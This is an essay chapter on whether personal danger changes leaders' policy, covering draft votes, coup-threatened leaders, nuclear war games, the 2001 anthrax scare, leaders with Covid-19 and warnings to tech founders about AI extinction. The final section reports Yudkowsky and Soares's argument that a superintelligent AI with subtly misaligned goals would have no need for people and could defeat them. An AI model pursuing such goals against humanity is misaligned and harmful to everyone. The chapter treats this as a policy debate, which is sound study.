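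Suppose later that day, before she has signed anything, her security officer offers the family places in a deep bunker outside the capital. The bunker also meets every condition the experiments have identified. She believes it would work, she can accept at once, and she needs nobody else's consent. If she accepted, a psychologist measuring whether the warning led her to protect herself would record a success, but as with any shelter, she would have less reason to sign the agreement.

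## 1990 to 2026: Studies of officials with a personal stake in the outcome

Fear-appeal experiments show how frightening messages affect people who mostly have no power over policy. Other researchers have asked whether people who stand to lose from a policy oppose it more than people who don't. Among the general public, the difference is usually small.

In 1990 the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the American evidence on whether self-interest shapes opinions about policy. They defined self-interest as a fairly immediate effect on the material well-being of a person or their family, and found that it explained little of what people thought. Party loyalties and long-held values predicted opinions far better. In 1978, for example, Sears and two colleagues had found that Americans with a relative or close friend serving in Vietnam held much the same views of the war as everyone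 else.

Sears and Funk found exceptions where the stakes were large and clear. When Californians voted in 1978 to cut property taxes, homeowners could estimate their savings, and they supported the cut more strongly than tenants did.

Some critics think Sears and Funk underestimate self-interest. ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self Interest* reports that roughly three-quarters of unemployed people, but fewer than half of full-time workers, think the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed. PoliSciData's *Separating Self-Interest from Group Bias* describes an experiment that found clear self-interest among older Americans facing possible cuts to Medicare, their public health insurance. But people can easily see what they would gain or lose from such policies, so these results also fit the exception Sears and Funk allowed.

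Danger to one's own life can affect political views just as clearly. In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates at random to decide which young men to draft first. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker showed in 2011 that men whose dates put them at higher risk of being drafted became more antiwar and voted more Democratic than men with safer dates. Some of the difference was still detectable in interviews in the 1990s.

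### Legislators with sons of draft age

Members of Congress might respond to a personal stake more than voters do, because they know what is in a bill and can vote on it, or less, because their party and constituents are watching. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) tested this with votes on conscription during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

The researchers identified 248 roll-call votes from 1917 to 1974 and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, which was sometimes unclear. In 1917, for example, isolationists backed an amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill provided for a draft without first calling for volunteers. The researchers kept the 140 votes whose direction was clear. They then searched census records, obituaries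 and biographies for the families of the 2,287 legislators who had voted, and found 5,737 children.

The study compared legislators who had a son of draft age with legislators whose children of that age were all daughters. The government drafted only men, and parents don't choose a child's sex, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. In the main analysis, "draft age" included sons up to four years below the minimum age, since they might become eligible before the war ended.

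Legislators with draft-age sons voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for those with only daughters of that age. After allowing for the total number of children and of sons, the gap was 11 percentage points. Among legislators voting on the same measure, it was between 7 and 8 points. The plausible range for that smaller estimate runs from almost zero to about 15 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Legislators in the president's party were 11 points more likely to support the draft, which suggests that having a son at risk may have mattered about as much as party loyalty.

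### Why the comparison is convincing

The two groups of legislators were similar in party, age, income and length of service, as expected if chance alone had divided them. But McGuirk and colleagues did not rely only on that comparison.

They also compared legislators whose only son was just young enough for the draft with those whose only son was just too old. Support for conscription was about 19 points higher among those whose son was just too old. Among legislators with an only daughter, whether she was above or below the age limit made no difference.

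The researchers then followed the same legislators over time, as their children moved into and out of draft age. A draft-age son still lowered support by 6 to 11 points relative to a draft-age daughter. A legislator's fixed political beliefs can't explain this, because the study compares each legislator's own votes at different times.

The comparison with daughters may understate the effect, because a daughter's husband could be drafted too. Among legislators with daughters but no sons, those with draft-age daughters supported conscription in 61% of votes, compared with 67% for the others.

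A year after their youngest son passed the upper age limit for the draft, legislators were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription than a year before he passed it, relative to legislators whose youngest child was a daughter. That estimate is only marginally significant, but the estimate for three years afterwards was almost as large and had somewhat stronger statistical support. The effect then shrank but stayed positive.

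This helps rule out the possibility that having a son at risk simply taught legislators how much harm the draft did. A father who had learned that would probably have gone on opposing it for the sake of other people's sons. It is also very close to the ideal test of whether a personal danger influences a leader, because a son's birthday changes the danger to one family without changing the danger to the public.

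McGuirk and colleagues conclude that legislators responded to pure self-interest, which is a slightly cold description of parents who didn't want their sons to die. Some legislators lost sons, including Edward Pou of North Carolina in the First World War and John Murdock of Arizona in 1943. But the average risk was fairly small. The researchers estimate that the chance of dying in battle was 0.2% for men who registered for the draft and 1.2% for men who served. Families could also fear injury, or the trouble and expense of keeping a son out of the army.

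A single vote rarely decides whether a bill passes, so a politician could have done little to protect his son by voting no. He may have voted no because he couldn't bring himself to vote for sending his son to war. If so, a personal danger can influence a politician even when his vote does little to reduce it.

### Opposing the draft without opposing war

The researchers estimate that if every legislator had had a child at risk, 30 of the 88 votes in favour of conscription would have gone the other way. Those 30 include the Senate's rejection of proposals in 1970 to end the draft and in 1971 to withdraw from southeast Asia. The estimate assumes that all legislators would have reacted as those with a child at risk did, but it suggests that personal stakes could have changed national policy.

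Legislators with draft-age sons opposed the draft, but they had not necessarily turned against war. On votes unrelated to the draft, they sided with well-known supporters of war as often as other legislators did. Their votes against the draft would have protected other families' sons as well as their own, but a country can still fight a war with volunteers.

The researchers separately analysed 37 votes on the draft's age limits, where legislators could sometimes protect a son at the expense of other people's sons. If Congress was considering whether to raise the upper limit from 30 to 35, for example, a legislator with a 32-year-old son had a reason to vote no. But keeping the limit at 30 would leave a smaller pool of men to draw from, so each younger man would be more likely to be called up. Legislators whose sons' eligibility depended on the vote were about 11 percentage points less likely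 to take the pro-draft side.

Personal experience of war may have a broader effect. Responsible Statecraft (2020) describes research by the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi on American uses of force between 1816 and 1992. They found that when more legislators and senior officials were veterans, the United States was less likely to start wars but used more force once a conflict had begun. Veterans' reluctance to start wars could come from knowing what it is like to be in danger or from knowing what armies can and can't do.

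### Leaders who may die if they lose power

In their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans pointed out that leaders who lose an election usually go home, while those overthrown by soldiers or rebels often face exile, prison or death. Using records of leaders from much of the twentieth century, they found that leaders at high risk of violent overthrow were more likely to start international conflicts, but leaders who risked only electoral defeat were not.

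War can help a threatened leader survive. He can send officers he distrusts to the front, or attack a neighbouring country that shelters his rivals. A victory may win him enough support to stay in power, and a defeat leaves him little worse off if his enemies were going to kill him anyway. Goemans used similar reasoning in an earlier book to explain why Germany's leaders fought on in the First World War. They expected even a modest defeat to bring down their regime, so they kept gambling on a large victory.

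To illustrate the gamble with invented numbers, suppose a dictator has a 60% chance of dying in a coup if he stays at peace. If he starts a war, he has an even chance of winning. Victory would reduce his risk of death to 10% and defeat would raise it to 90%, so his overall risk would be 50%, lower than if he stayed at peace. A dictator with only a 20% risk at peace would more than double it by starting the same war.

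If the war also had a 10% chance of turning nuclear and killing everyone, the first dictator's risk of death in a war would rise to 55%, which is still less than the 60% he faces at peace. An adviser could truthfully tell him that a nuclear war would kill him and his children, but if he cared only about his own survival, he would still fight.

A similar danger arises when a nuclear-armed leader is losing a conventional war and expects the victors to kill him. Using a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire might be his best hope of staying alive. This is another reason to doubt that threatening enemy leaders, as Carter's targeting directive did, always makes them more careful, since a leader also needs to believe that he will be safe if he holds back.

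These findings are less certain than those about the draft. Leaders don't face coups at random, and instability in a region may cause both coups and wars. Researchers also have to estimate how much danger a leader was in, whereas a son's age is recorded. Even so, the main conclusion is plausible: fear of death discourages war only if peace is safer for the leader.

If leaders are careful because they value the years they have left, older leaders might take more risks. In a 2005 study of disputes between countries from 1875 to 2002, Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam found that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. The pattern did not hold in dictatorships dominated by one person.

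A link between leaders' age and war could have many causes other than nearness to death. An older leader may be more confident or more anxious to leave a legacy, and voters may prefer experienced leaders when war already looks likely. Some people also want to hurry AI because they have little time left and hope to live long enough to benefit from it. Age is therefore a poor measure of how a leader feels about dying.

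### Do officials respond like everyone else?

In a 2022 study, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined paired experiments, in which researchers had given the same test to political elites and to ordinary citizens. He asked whether changing the information participants received affected the two groups differently. If officials react to information much as the public does, experiments on ordinary people are a better guide to leaders than they might seem.

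Experiments usually did not detect a difference between how elites and the public responded. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined Kertzer's study in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* and report that only 19 of the 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. That result held up in many of their checks. But experiments on officials often have small samples, which can easily miss a real difference, so these results don't show that the two groups respond in the same way.

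Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for demographic differences. Officials tend to be older and better educated than the public, for example, and more of them are men. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps in political attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise.

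Officials may also be no less self-serving than other people. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found that the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

These results make it somewhat more reasonable to apply the average effects from fear-appeal research to officials. They suggest that a frightening briefing would have a modest influence on a minister, about the same as on anyone else. But the results come from hypothetical survey questions, and ministers may respond differently when a decision could get them killed.

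### What officials said in nuclear war games

War games are a little closer to such a decision, because players have to argue with colleagues and face the consequences of their choices for the rest of the game. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the declassified records of games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. He found that they decided against nuclear attacks, and he examined the reasons they gave.

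His evidence came from 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, according to a review by Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*. Some players also faced real crises, including McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to games that the economist Thomas Schelling had designed a few months earlier.

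Pauly sorted the players' explanations into five kinds. Players mentioned deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, in 12 games. In nine, they said nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not help, and in eight they worried about reputation. They raised ethical objections in only two or three games (Ludvik gives both figures) and concern about setting a precedent in one. Players could give several reasons per game, but in five games they gave only deterrence.

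These discussions were practical, as records from individual games show. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. Nobody would assure them that a nuclear strike would not lead to a wider war, or that a wider war would achieve anything worthwhile. Another game, DETEX, was designed to make small nuclear weapons attractive and less risky to use, but its players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would stop further attacks.

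Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. Pauly counted the EPSILON discussion as deterrence, for example, but the players also said that nuclear weapons had no military use there. Ludvik adds that the published descriptions of the scenarios are often too brief to show whether restraint was surprising. One is just "Poland crisis", and NATO had little reason to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union was only suppressing a revolt in Poland.

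Of the five reasons, fear of retaliation comes closest to fear for one's own life, since a Soviet attack on Washington would have killed many of the players. But Pauly's categories don't separate fear for oneself from fear for the country. The players also saw good reasons to hold back even though they knew no real missiles were coming, so leaders may not need to feel personally frightened to choose restraint.

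The lack of moral language is also hard to interpret. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of war games at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that advised the US military), points out that many of RAND's staff in the 1950s had fled or lived through the Second World War. People with that experience might talk about military usefulness because their colleagues expected it, even if the idea of killing millions appalled them.

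Officials in Pauly's records were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. The wider public does not seem especially cautious either. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in *Atomic Aversion* that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them largely by their military usefulness.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Kertzer, who compared how much people change their answers when the information changes. If a warning reduced support for a nuclear strike from 50% to 40% among students and from 20% to 10% among officials, both groups would have responded equally, but the officials would still be far more cautious. The officials may have been more cautious because they were older or because they knew more about what nuclear weapons do.

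War games can end in nuclear war, as Proud Prophet did in 1983. Fear of retaliation can hold players back early in a crisis but fail to stop them once they think the other side is about to fire.

### From a draft vote to extinction

A legislator with a 20-year-old son could easily see how a conscription bill might affect their family. The bill gave the ages of the men it covered, the army might call the son up within months, and the legislator could vote against it. Sears and Funk expected self-interest to matter in cases like this, where the personal consequences were clear, near and avoidable.

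Human extinction would be a far greater loss, but it is much harder to connect to a particular vote. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and nobody can say when it would happen. A leader who restrains his own country could still die because of what another country does. Some people who warn about AI put the chance of extinction far above the 0.2% chance that a man registered for the draft would die in battle. But legislators who doubt those estimates may respond more to the smaller risk from the draft, which comes with a call-up date.

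Repeating the draft study for extinction would also be difficult. McGuirk and colleagues could compare politicians who had sons with those who had daughters because the law put only sons at risk, but extinction would kill both. Researchers could compare politicians who have children with those who have none, but people choose whether to have children, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

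The draft study shows that legislators are more willing to support a dangerous policy when other people's children bear the risk. Human extinction is a different problem because it would kill leaders' children along with everyone else's. If leaders neglect that danger, the more likely reasons are that they don't believe in it, think it is too far off, or see no way to prevent it.

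## 2001 to 2021: Officials exposed to anthrax and Covid-19

Anthrax and Covid-19 are a good test of whether personal risk makes leaders more cautious, because both dangers were immediate and governments could do something about them. Extinction, by contrast, may be too remote to influence a legislator's vote. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to two senators, and a White House alarm led senior officials to think they had been breathing poison. In 2020, several heads of government caught Covid-19 after playing it down.

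### The letters and the alarm

The first anthrax letters went to newsrooms a week after the September 11 attacks. Later ones went to two Democratic senators, Majority Leader Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. One of Daschle's staff opened his letter on 15 October, and a Senate office building closed for three months. In all, twenty-two people fell ill and five died, none of them politicians.

Three days later, a White House sensor for radioactive, chemical and biological agents went off, according to Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*, part of which appears in WFAE's *Excerpt* (2008). Officials thought that everyone who had entered the Situation Room that day might die, including Vice President Dick Cheney. President George W. Bush was in Shanghai with his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. In The Blaze's *Condi Rice Recalls Moment She and Bush May Have Been Poisoned* (2011), Rice remembered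 Cheney saying by video that detectors had found botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis, and that those exposed were going to die. They included Bush, Rice and Secretary of State Colin Powell.

Scientists tested the sample on mice. According to The Daily Beast, Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, told her that if the mice ended up "feet up, we're toast". The mice lived, and the alarm was false. Mayer and Rice are probably describing the same event, although Mayer doesn't name the poison and one of her sources remembered a suspected nerve attack. If Mayer has the date right, Cheney gave a dinner speech in New York that evening, though he may not have known about the alarm yet. In The White House's *Vice President Cheney Delivers Remarks* (2001), he joked that the hotel was "a lot nicer than our cave".

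Few leaders have received such a direct warning that they might soon die. But Cheney was reporting an emergency rather than arguing for a policy, and the fear lasted only until the test results came back.

### What officials already feared

Cheney had worried about biological weapons for years. Scahill's *Germ Boys and Yes Men* traces his interest to the 1991 Gulf War, when he was defence secretary. His chief of staff, Lewis Libby, had published a novel about a smallpox epidemic in 1996. After September 11, Libby showed Cheney a video of Dark Winter, an exercise held that summer that simulated the spread of smallpox across the United States. Cheney then insisted that the National Security Council receive a briefing on biological attack. The briefing took place on 20 September, four weeks before the alarm. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, was also alarmed before doctors diagnosed the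 first anthrax case. According to *The Anthrax Letters*, he told a colleague that the country was "grossly unprepared" for a biological attack.

Cheney had taken private precautions before the alarm too. Dawn's *Cheney moved to undisclosed location* (2001) reported that he had been staying at a secret, secure site since 7 October, when American air raids on Afghanistan began. Mayer writes that Cheney insisted on leaving the White House for a bunker on 29 October, after ten more days of frightening reports. He also travelled with a gas mask and a protective suit. The alarm may have made him more careful, but he had rehearsed for nuclear war in the 1980s, and his staff were already keeping him in hiding before the alarm.

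September 11 therefore better explains most of what officials did that autumn. Former officials told Mayer that every day Bush and Cheney received unchecked intelligence about further attacks. Those reports would have kept them frightened whether or not a sensor had gone off.

### Vaccines, drugs and money

The US health department's annual spending on biodefence rose about 14-fold, from $294 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2001 to $4.1 billion in 2006, according to *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013). The paper puts total federal spending on civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the amount budgeted for the final year. Only $13.9 billion of that went to programmes devoted solely to biodefence. The rest went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and research on infectious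 diseases, so the total overstates how much the government spent purely out of fear of an attack.

The largest programme devoted purely to biodefence was Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004. It set aside $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and drugs that companies had little reason to develop because the government was almost the only buyer. The Senate passed it by 99 votes to none, so senators whose offices had received anthrax voted no differently from the others.

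Smallpox vaccination is a better test, because leaders disagreed about it. Cheney wanted to vaccinate every citizen, but public health officials objected. One of them, Jerome Hauer, called the plan "hysterical", according to HuffPost's *Germ Warfare*. The vaccine kills roughly one or two per million first-time recipients, so vaccinating the whole country against a disease that no longer existed in nature could have killed several hundred people.

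In December 2002 Bush chose a smaller smallpox vaccination programme, compulsory for about half a million troops and voluntary for health workers, about 40,000 of whom volunteered. He took the vaccine himself, saying he couldn't order soldiers to accept a risk he wouldn't take, but said his family and staff would not receive it. Bush and Cheney had lived through the same alarm but disagreed about the vaccine, and Bush didn't think the danger justified vaccinating his own family.

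Only 2% of the money went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, according to an estimate cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. In July 2001, the administration had rejected a draft inspection agreement for the treaty banning these weapons. In December, two months after the letters, it proposed ending the negotiations altogether. Officials doubted that inspections would catch cheats, both before and after the attacks.

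### Iraq

Biological weapons were part of the case for invading Iraq in March 2003. In his memoir, quoted by Voice of America (2010), Bush wrote that the Egyptian president had privately warned an American general that Iraq had such weapons and would use them on American troops. Bush said the warning "had an impact on my thinking". After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

The anthrax letters may have made such claims easier to believe. Common Dreams' *A Key British Official Reminds Us of the Forgotten Anthrax Attack* (2009) recounts that Christopher Meyer, the British ambassador in Washington before the war, told a British inquiry that the letters had influenced American attitudes to Iraq more than he had realised at the time. Meyer had favoured the war and was speaking years later. In late October 2001, ABC News reported that government tests connected the anthrax to Iraq, which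 Common Dreams (2008) criticised as a serious and uncorrected error. So the letters could have increased support for war through false reports about Iraq as well as through fear.

It is harder to show that officials' fear for their own lives made a difference. ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* reports that White House insiders told Mayer the scare contributed to Cheney's insistence on hard-line tactics against terrorism. But Cheney had other reasons to be alarmed. TIME (2006) reports that he spoke of a new kind of threat, a "low-probability, high-impact event", after hearing in November 2001 that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist.

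People who had faced the same danger also disagreed about the war. Powell, who was among those supposedly poisoned, was the most reluctant of Bush's senior advisers to invade, although he later presented the case for war to the United Nations. Of the two senators who were sent anthrax, Daschle voted to authorise the war and Leahy voted against it. Personal danger didn't push everyone towards war, but four men are too few to rule out an effect.

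### Did more laboratories make people safer?

The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax came from the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Its suspect, Bruce Ivins, worked on anthrax vaccines there and killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one of the government's own biodefence scientists carried out the attack, and the government responded by paying many more people to work with dangerous microbes.

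The number of American laboratories with the highest level of containment rose from five before the attacks to about 15 by 2007, including those still planned. In a 2014 accident, dozens of government workers in Atlanta may have breathed live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. In 2015 the army discovered that one of its laboratories had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax for years.

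Invented numbers can illustrate the government's tradeoff. Suppose 1,000 people work with a dangerous microbe, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of a release is then about 1% a year. With 10,000 workers, it is nearly 10%. Even if their research cuts the deaths from each release by 80%, the laboratories will cause about twice as many deaths on average as they did with 1,000 workers. The expansion would be worthwhile only if the research also prevented more deaths from natural epidemics or attacks by outsiders than the laboratories added.

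The biodefense spending may have helped, since much of it paid for general research on infectious disease. Congress also tightened security in 2002 by requiring background checks on people who handle the most dangerous microbes. But bioterrorism had killed nobody in the United States in the twentieth century, so the benefit of preparing for an outside attack was speculative. Insiders were a known danger, and giving more people access to the microbes probably increased it.

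### Johnson in intensive care

In March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, boasted about shaking hands with everybody. He ordered a national lockdown on 23 March and tested positive on 27 March. He went into hospital on 5 April and spent three nights in intensive care. His illness can't explain the lockdown, since the lockdown came first.

His later decisions do not suggest that illness had made him cautious. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* found that England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland reopened more gradually, though none of their leaders had been in intensive care. In August the government subsidised restaurant meals, and The Doctor reports that the inquiry found this scheme inconsistent with the government's own public health advice.

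Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* quotes the inquiry as saying that Johnson "repeatedly changed his mind" about tougher rules when cases rose that autumn. The inquiry thought a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second national lockdown, which began on 5 November. The inquiry's summary attributes none of these decisions to his illness. Henrys reported that when the inquiry's report came out in November 2025, Johnson complained that it had not answered whether lockdowns were worthwhile.

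Johnson's illness does seem to have changed his policy on obesity. In 2019 he had promised to review taxes on unhealthy food. On 27 July 2020 his government announced limits on advertising and promoting such food, and he said he had been too fat when he fell ill. This is unusually good evidence that coming close to death affected a leader's policy, because we know his earlier view and he gave the reason within months. The change addressed obesity, which he believed had put him in danger, rather than the speed of reopening. His government later delayed some of the measures.

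### Trump and Bolsonaro

Donald Trump announced on 2 October 2020 that he had Covid-19. He had often compared it to flu, and Think Global Health counted at least 27 occasions since 1 September when he or his staff had defied official health guidelines. He spent three nights in hospital, where doctors gave him an experimental antibody treatment that few other people could get. On 5 October he told Americans not to be afraid of Covid, returned to the White House and took off his mask on the balcony. A week later he was holding rallies again. He promised to make the antibody treatment free, and regulators authorised it in November, but he still didn't support a national mask mandate.

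In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed parts of a mask law on 3 July 2020, including the requirement to wear masks in shops and churches. He tested positive four days later and was mildly ill. On 21 October he cancelled his health ministry's plan to buy 46 million doses of a Chinese vaccine, though Brazil later bought it. TIME's *Will Trump's COVID-19 Infection Change the Way He Manages the Pandemic?* judged that infection had not materially changed Bolsonaro's approach or Johnson's, but Quartz's *How getting Covid-19 affected world leaders' pandemic response* described a "minor but notable" effect on leaders who had recovered.

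Three cases are too few to show whether illness changes leaders. These men had played down the virus and taken few precautions, which made them more likely to catch it and perhaps harder to persuade. Each also had to consider the economy and voters, and Trump faced an election a month after his diagnosis.

A leader who recovers from Covid-19 has evidence that the disease is survivable and, for a while, some immunity. A purely selfish leader would therefore have more reason to support restrictions before catching the virus than afterwards.

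### What infection did to members of Congress

*The Effects of COVID-19 Infection on Opposition to COVID-19 Policies* covers a larger sample: 230 members of Congress who caught the virus between January 2020 and May 2022. The researchers collected 84,206 tweets by members about Covid-19 and used a language model to identify tweets opposing measures such as mask rules and vaccine mandates. They then estimated what each infected member would have posted without the infection.

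Infected members posted about 30% fewer messages of opposition over the next four weeks. They posted slightly more messages overall, so they had not just been too ill to post. The drop was larger among Republicans, who had opposed the measures more to begin with. It shrank over the following weeks and had vanished after about 12. In press releases, which take more effort and commit a politician more firmly, opposition fell by only about 2%.

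The study is good evidence that personal experience affects what politicians say, but it didn't cover their votes. It also can't show whether they changed their minds, because a legislator who has just caught a disease after mocking the precautions against it has an obvious reason to keep quiet for a few weeks.

A leader's illness might also influence policy by alarming the public, but Trump's had only small effects. Tanase, Kerr and colleagues (*COVID-19 risk perception and hoax beliefs in the US*, 2022) surveyed different groups of Americans before and after his diagnosis. They found no change in how risky people thought the virus was, though conservatives became less likely to call it a hoax. Cohen, Talarowski and colleagues (*Increased mask adherence after important politician infected with COVID-19*, 2022) observed people in Philadelphia's parks and shopping streets. The share wearing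 masks correctly rose from 44% to 51%, but the share with no mask did not fall, so the news apparently led some people who already wore masks to wear them properly.

### Fear that fades

In 2001 frightened officials responded mostly with protective measures. Some were for themselves, such as Cheney's bunker, but most of the money went on vaccines, drugs and research that could help everyone. Selfish leaders would have done less for the public, though these measures did little to stop anyone from making biological weapons. Fear may also have contributed to the invasion of Iraq, but the evidence suggests that officials feared for the country much more than for themselves. The leaders who caught Covid-19 in 2020 returned to roughly the policies they had favoured before.

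The timing in Congress resembles that of the draft votes, where legislators became more willing to support conscription once their sons were too old to serve. In both cases, politicians changed their positions while they or their families were in danger and changed back when the danger passed. Emergency spending can pass within weeks, but a treaty usually takes years to negotiate, so a leader's fear would have to last much longer than it did in these cases to produce one.

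## 2012 to 2026: Telling leaders that AI could kill them

The officials of 2001 and 2020 feared poisons and germs that had already killed people. No AI has yet tried to wipe out humanity, so campaigners who want leaders to fear AI have to rely on argument. Heads of technology companies have been hearing the argument that AI could kill them since at least 2012, and some responded by building AI themselves.

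### Hassabis and Musk

Elon Musk met Demis Hassabis in 2012 at the California factory of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair account, Musk said that the Mars colony he wanted to build would give people a refuge if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Hassabis raised the danger first, and Musk then sat in silence for almost a minute. If Dowd is right, Musk was already worried about AI, and Hassabis only told him that his escape plan wouldn't work.

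In *Complaint*, filed when he sued OpenAI, Musk (2024) described the conversation without mentioning Mars. He said that Hassabis had emphasised the dangers of AI, and that he himself became increasingly concerned afterwards that it could threaten humanity. Musk had reason to present himself as humanity's defender in a lawsuit, but Isaacson also thought the conversation had impressed him.

Hassabis's reply comes close to an argument about personal mortality because it ruled out individuals protecting themselves. But Musk presented Mars as a way to save the species, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he was thinking of his own death.

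### From investor to competitor

According to Isaacson, Musk first responded to the warning from DeepMind's founder by investing about $5 million in the company, as a way of keeping an eye on it.

Musk says that in 2013 he told Larry Page, who ran Google, that AI might make people irrelevant or even extinct. Page answered that this would merely be "the next stage of evolution". If Musk reported him fairly, Page didn't deny the danger but didn't mind it either, so more evidence about the risk would not have changed his view.

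At the end of the year, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it first, and spent an hour on a call urging Hassabis not to sell. They failed. Musk then held a series of dinners to discuss AI safety and ways to counter Google. In 2015 he met President Barack Obama, explained the dangers and argued for regulation. He felt that Obama understood, "but regulation never came".

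Sam Altman had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then proposed to Musk that they found a non-profit laboratory, which became OpenAI, to try to catch up with Google. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying, "There was no counterbalance." He put his own contribution at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

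An example with invented numbers shows why someone frightened of AI might start a rival laboratory, and how doing so could raise the risk. Suppose a founder thinks that Google's AI would have a 30% chance of killing everyone and that his own would have a 15% chance. Suppose also that Google is certain to succeed unless he gets there first, and that he has an even chance of doing so. Entering the race then lowers the overall risk from 30% to 22.5%. But if the race makes both teams hurry, and this raises each risk by half, to 45% and 22.5%, the overall risk is about 34%, which is higher than if he had stayed out.

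By late 2018 Musk had given up on OpenAI's chances. In an email quoted by PC Gamer, he wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI had redacted. A trial exhibit reproduced by Digitpatrox gives the name as Demis. Musk was still worried about the man who had warned him six years earlier, and he concluded that he should respond by spending more on AI.

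In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. That same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. In January 2026 SpaceX's board approved a large share award for Musk if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (Seetharaman and Stempel, 2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI merged the next month. The merged company is now working on both AI and a refuge on Mars, which by Hassabis's reasoning could not protect anyone from AI.

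The warning probably sped up AI development. Musk claimed in his complaint that OpenAI would not have existed without him, and if so, his alarm helped create a second leading laboratory and later a third company. But the lawsuit gave him a reason to claim credit, and Altman might have found other backers. Musk also spent years asking governments for regulation, with less success than he had founding companies.

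### "Their own kids"

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the personal argument most openly in an article for TIME in March 2023, a week after the open letter. He thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track chip sales, and limit computing power, lowering the limit over the years as programmers learned to train models more efficiently.

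Yudkowsky reasoned that ordinary political reasons would never persuade governments to accept such a large demand, and that it would succeed only if policymakers realised that carrying on as usual meant "their own kids are going to die too". He wrote that if governments did act, he and his partner would hold each other and say that maybe a girl called Nina would live.

He and Nate Soares developed the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose precisely what the systems will pursue. A superintelligent AI whose goals differed even slightly from ours, they say, would have no need for people and could easily defeat them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. In this argument, the reader is in danger only because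 everyone is, so a reader who doubts one of the earlier steps has no reason to feel personally threatened.

Leaders' ages help explain why Yudkowsky mentioned their children. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. A 75-year-old senator might have a 40% chance of dying of something else before then, so his chance of being killed by AI would be only 12%. His 40-year-old daughter might have a 3% chance of dying of something else first, so her chance of being killed by AI would be 19%. She would also lose far more years of life.

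### What Soares heard in Washington

Many people who worry about extinction talk to officials about other dangers instead, such as terrorists using chatbots to make weapons. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons not to do this. Listeners notice when speakers argue for something other than what worries them most. Officials respond better when they hear the main concern. Rules against bioterrorism or faked videos would not prevent superintelligence. There may also be too little time to lead people gradually from smaller worries to the largest one.

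His evidence for better responses comes mainly from private meetings since mid-2023. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak frankly, and the boldest suggested that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. An elected official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe people "completely off the map", and thought this could start within three years.

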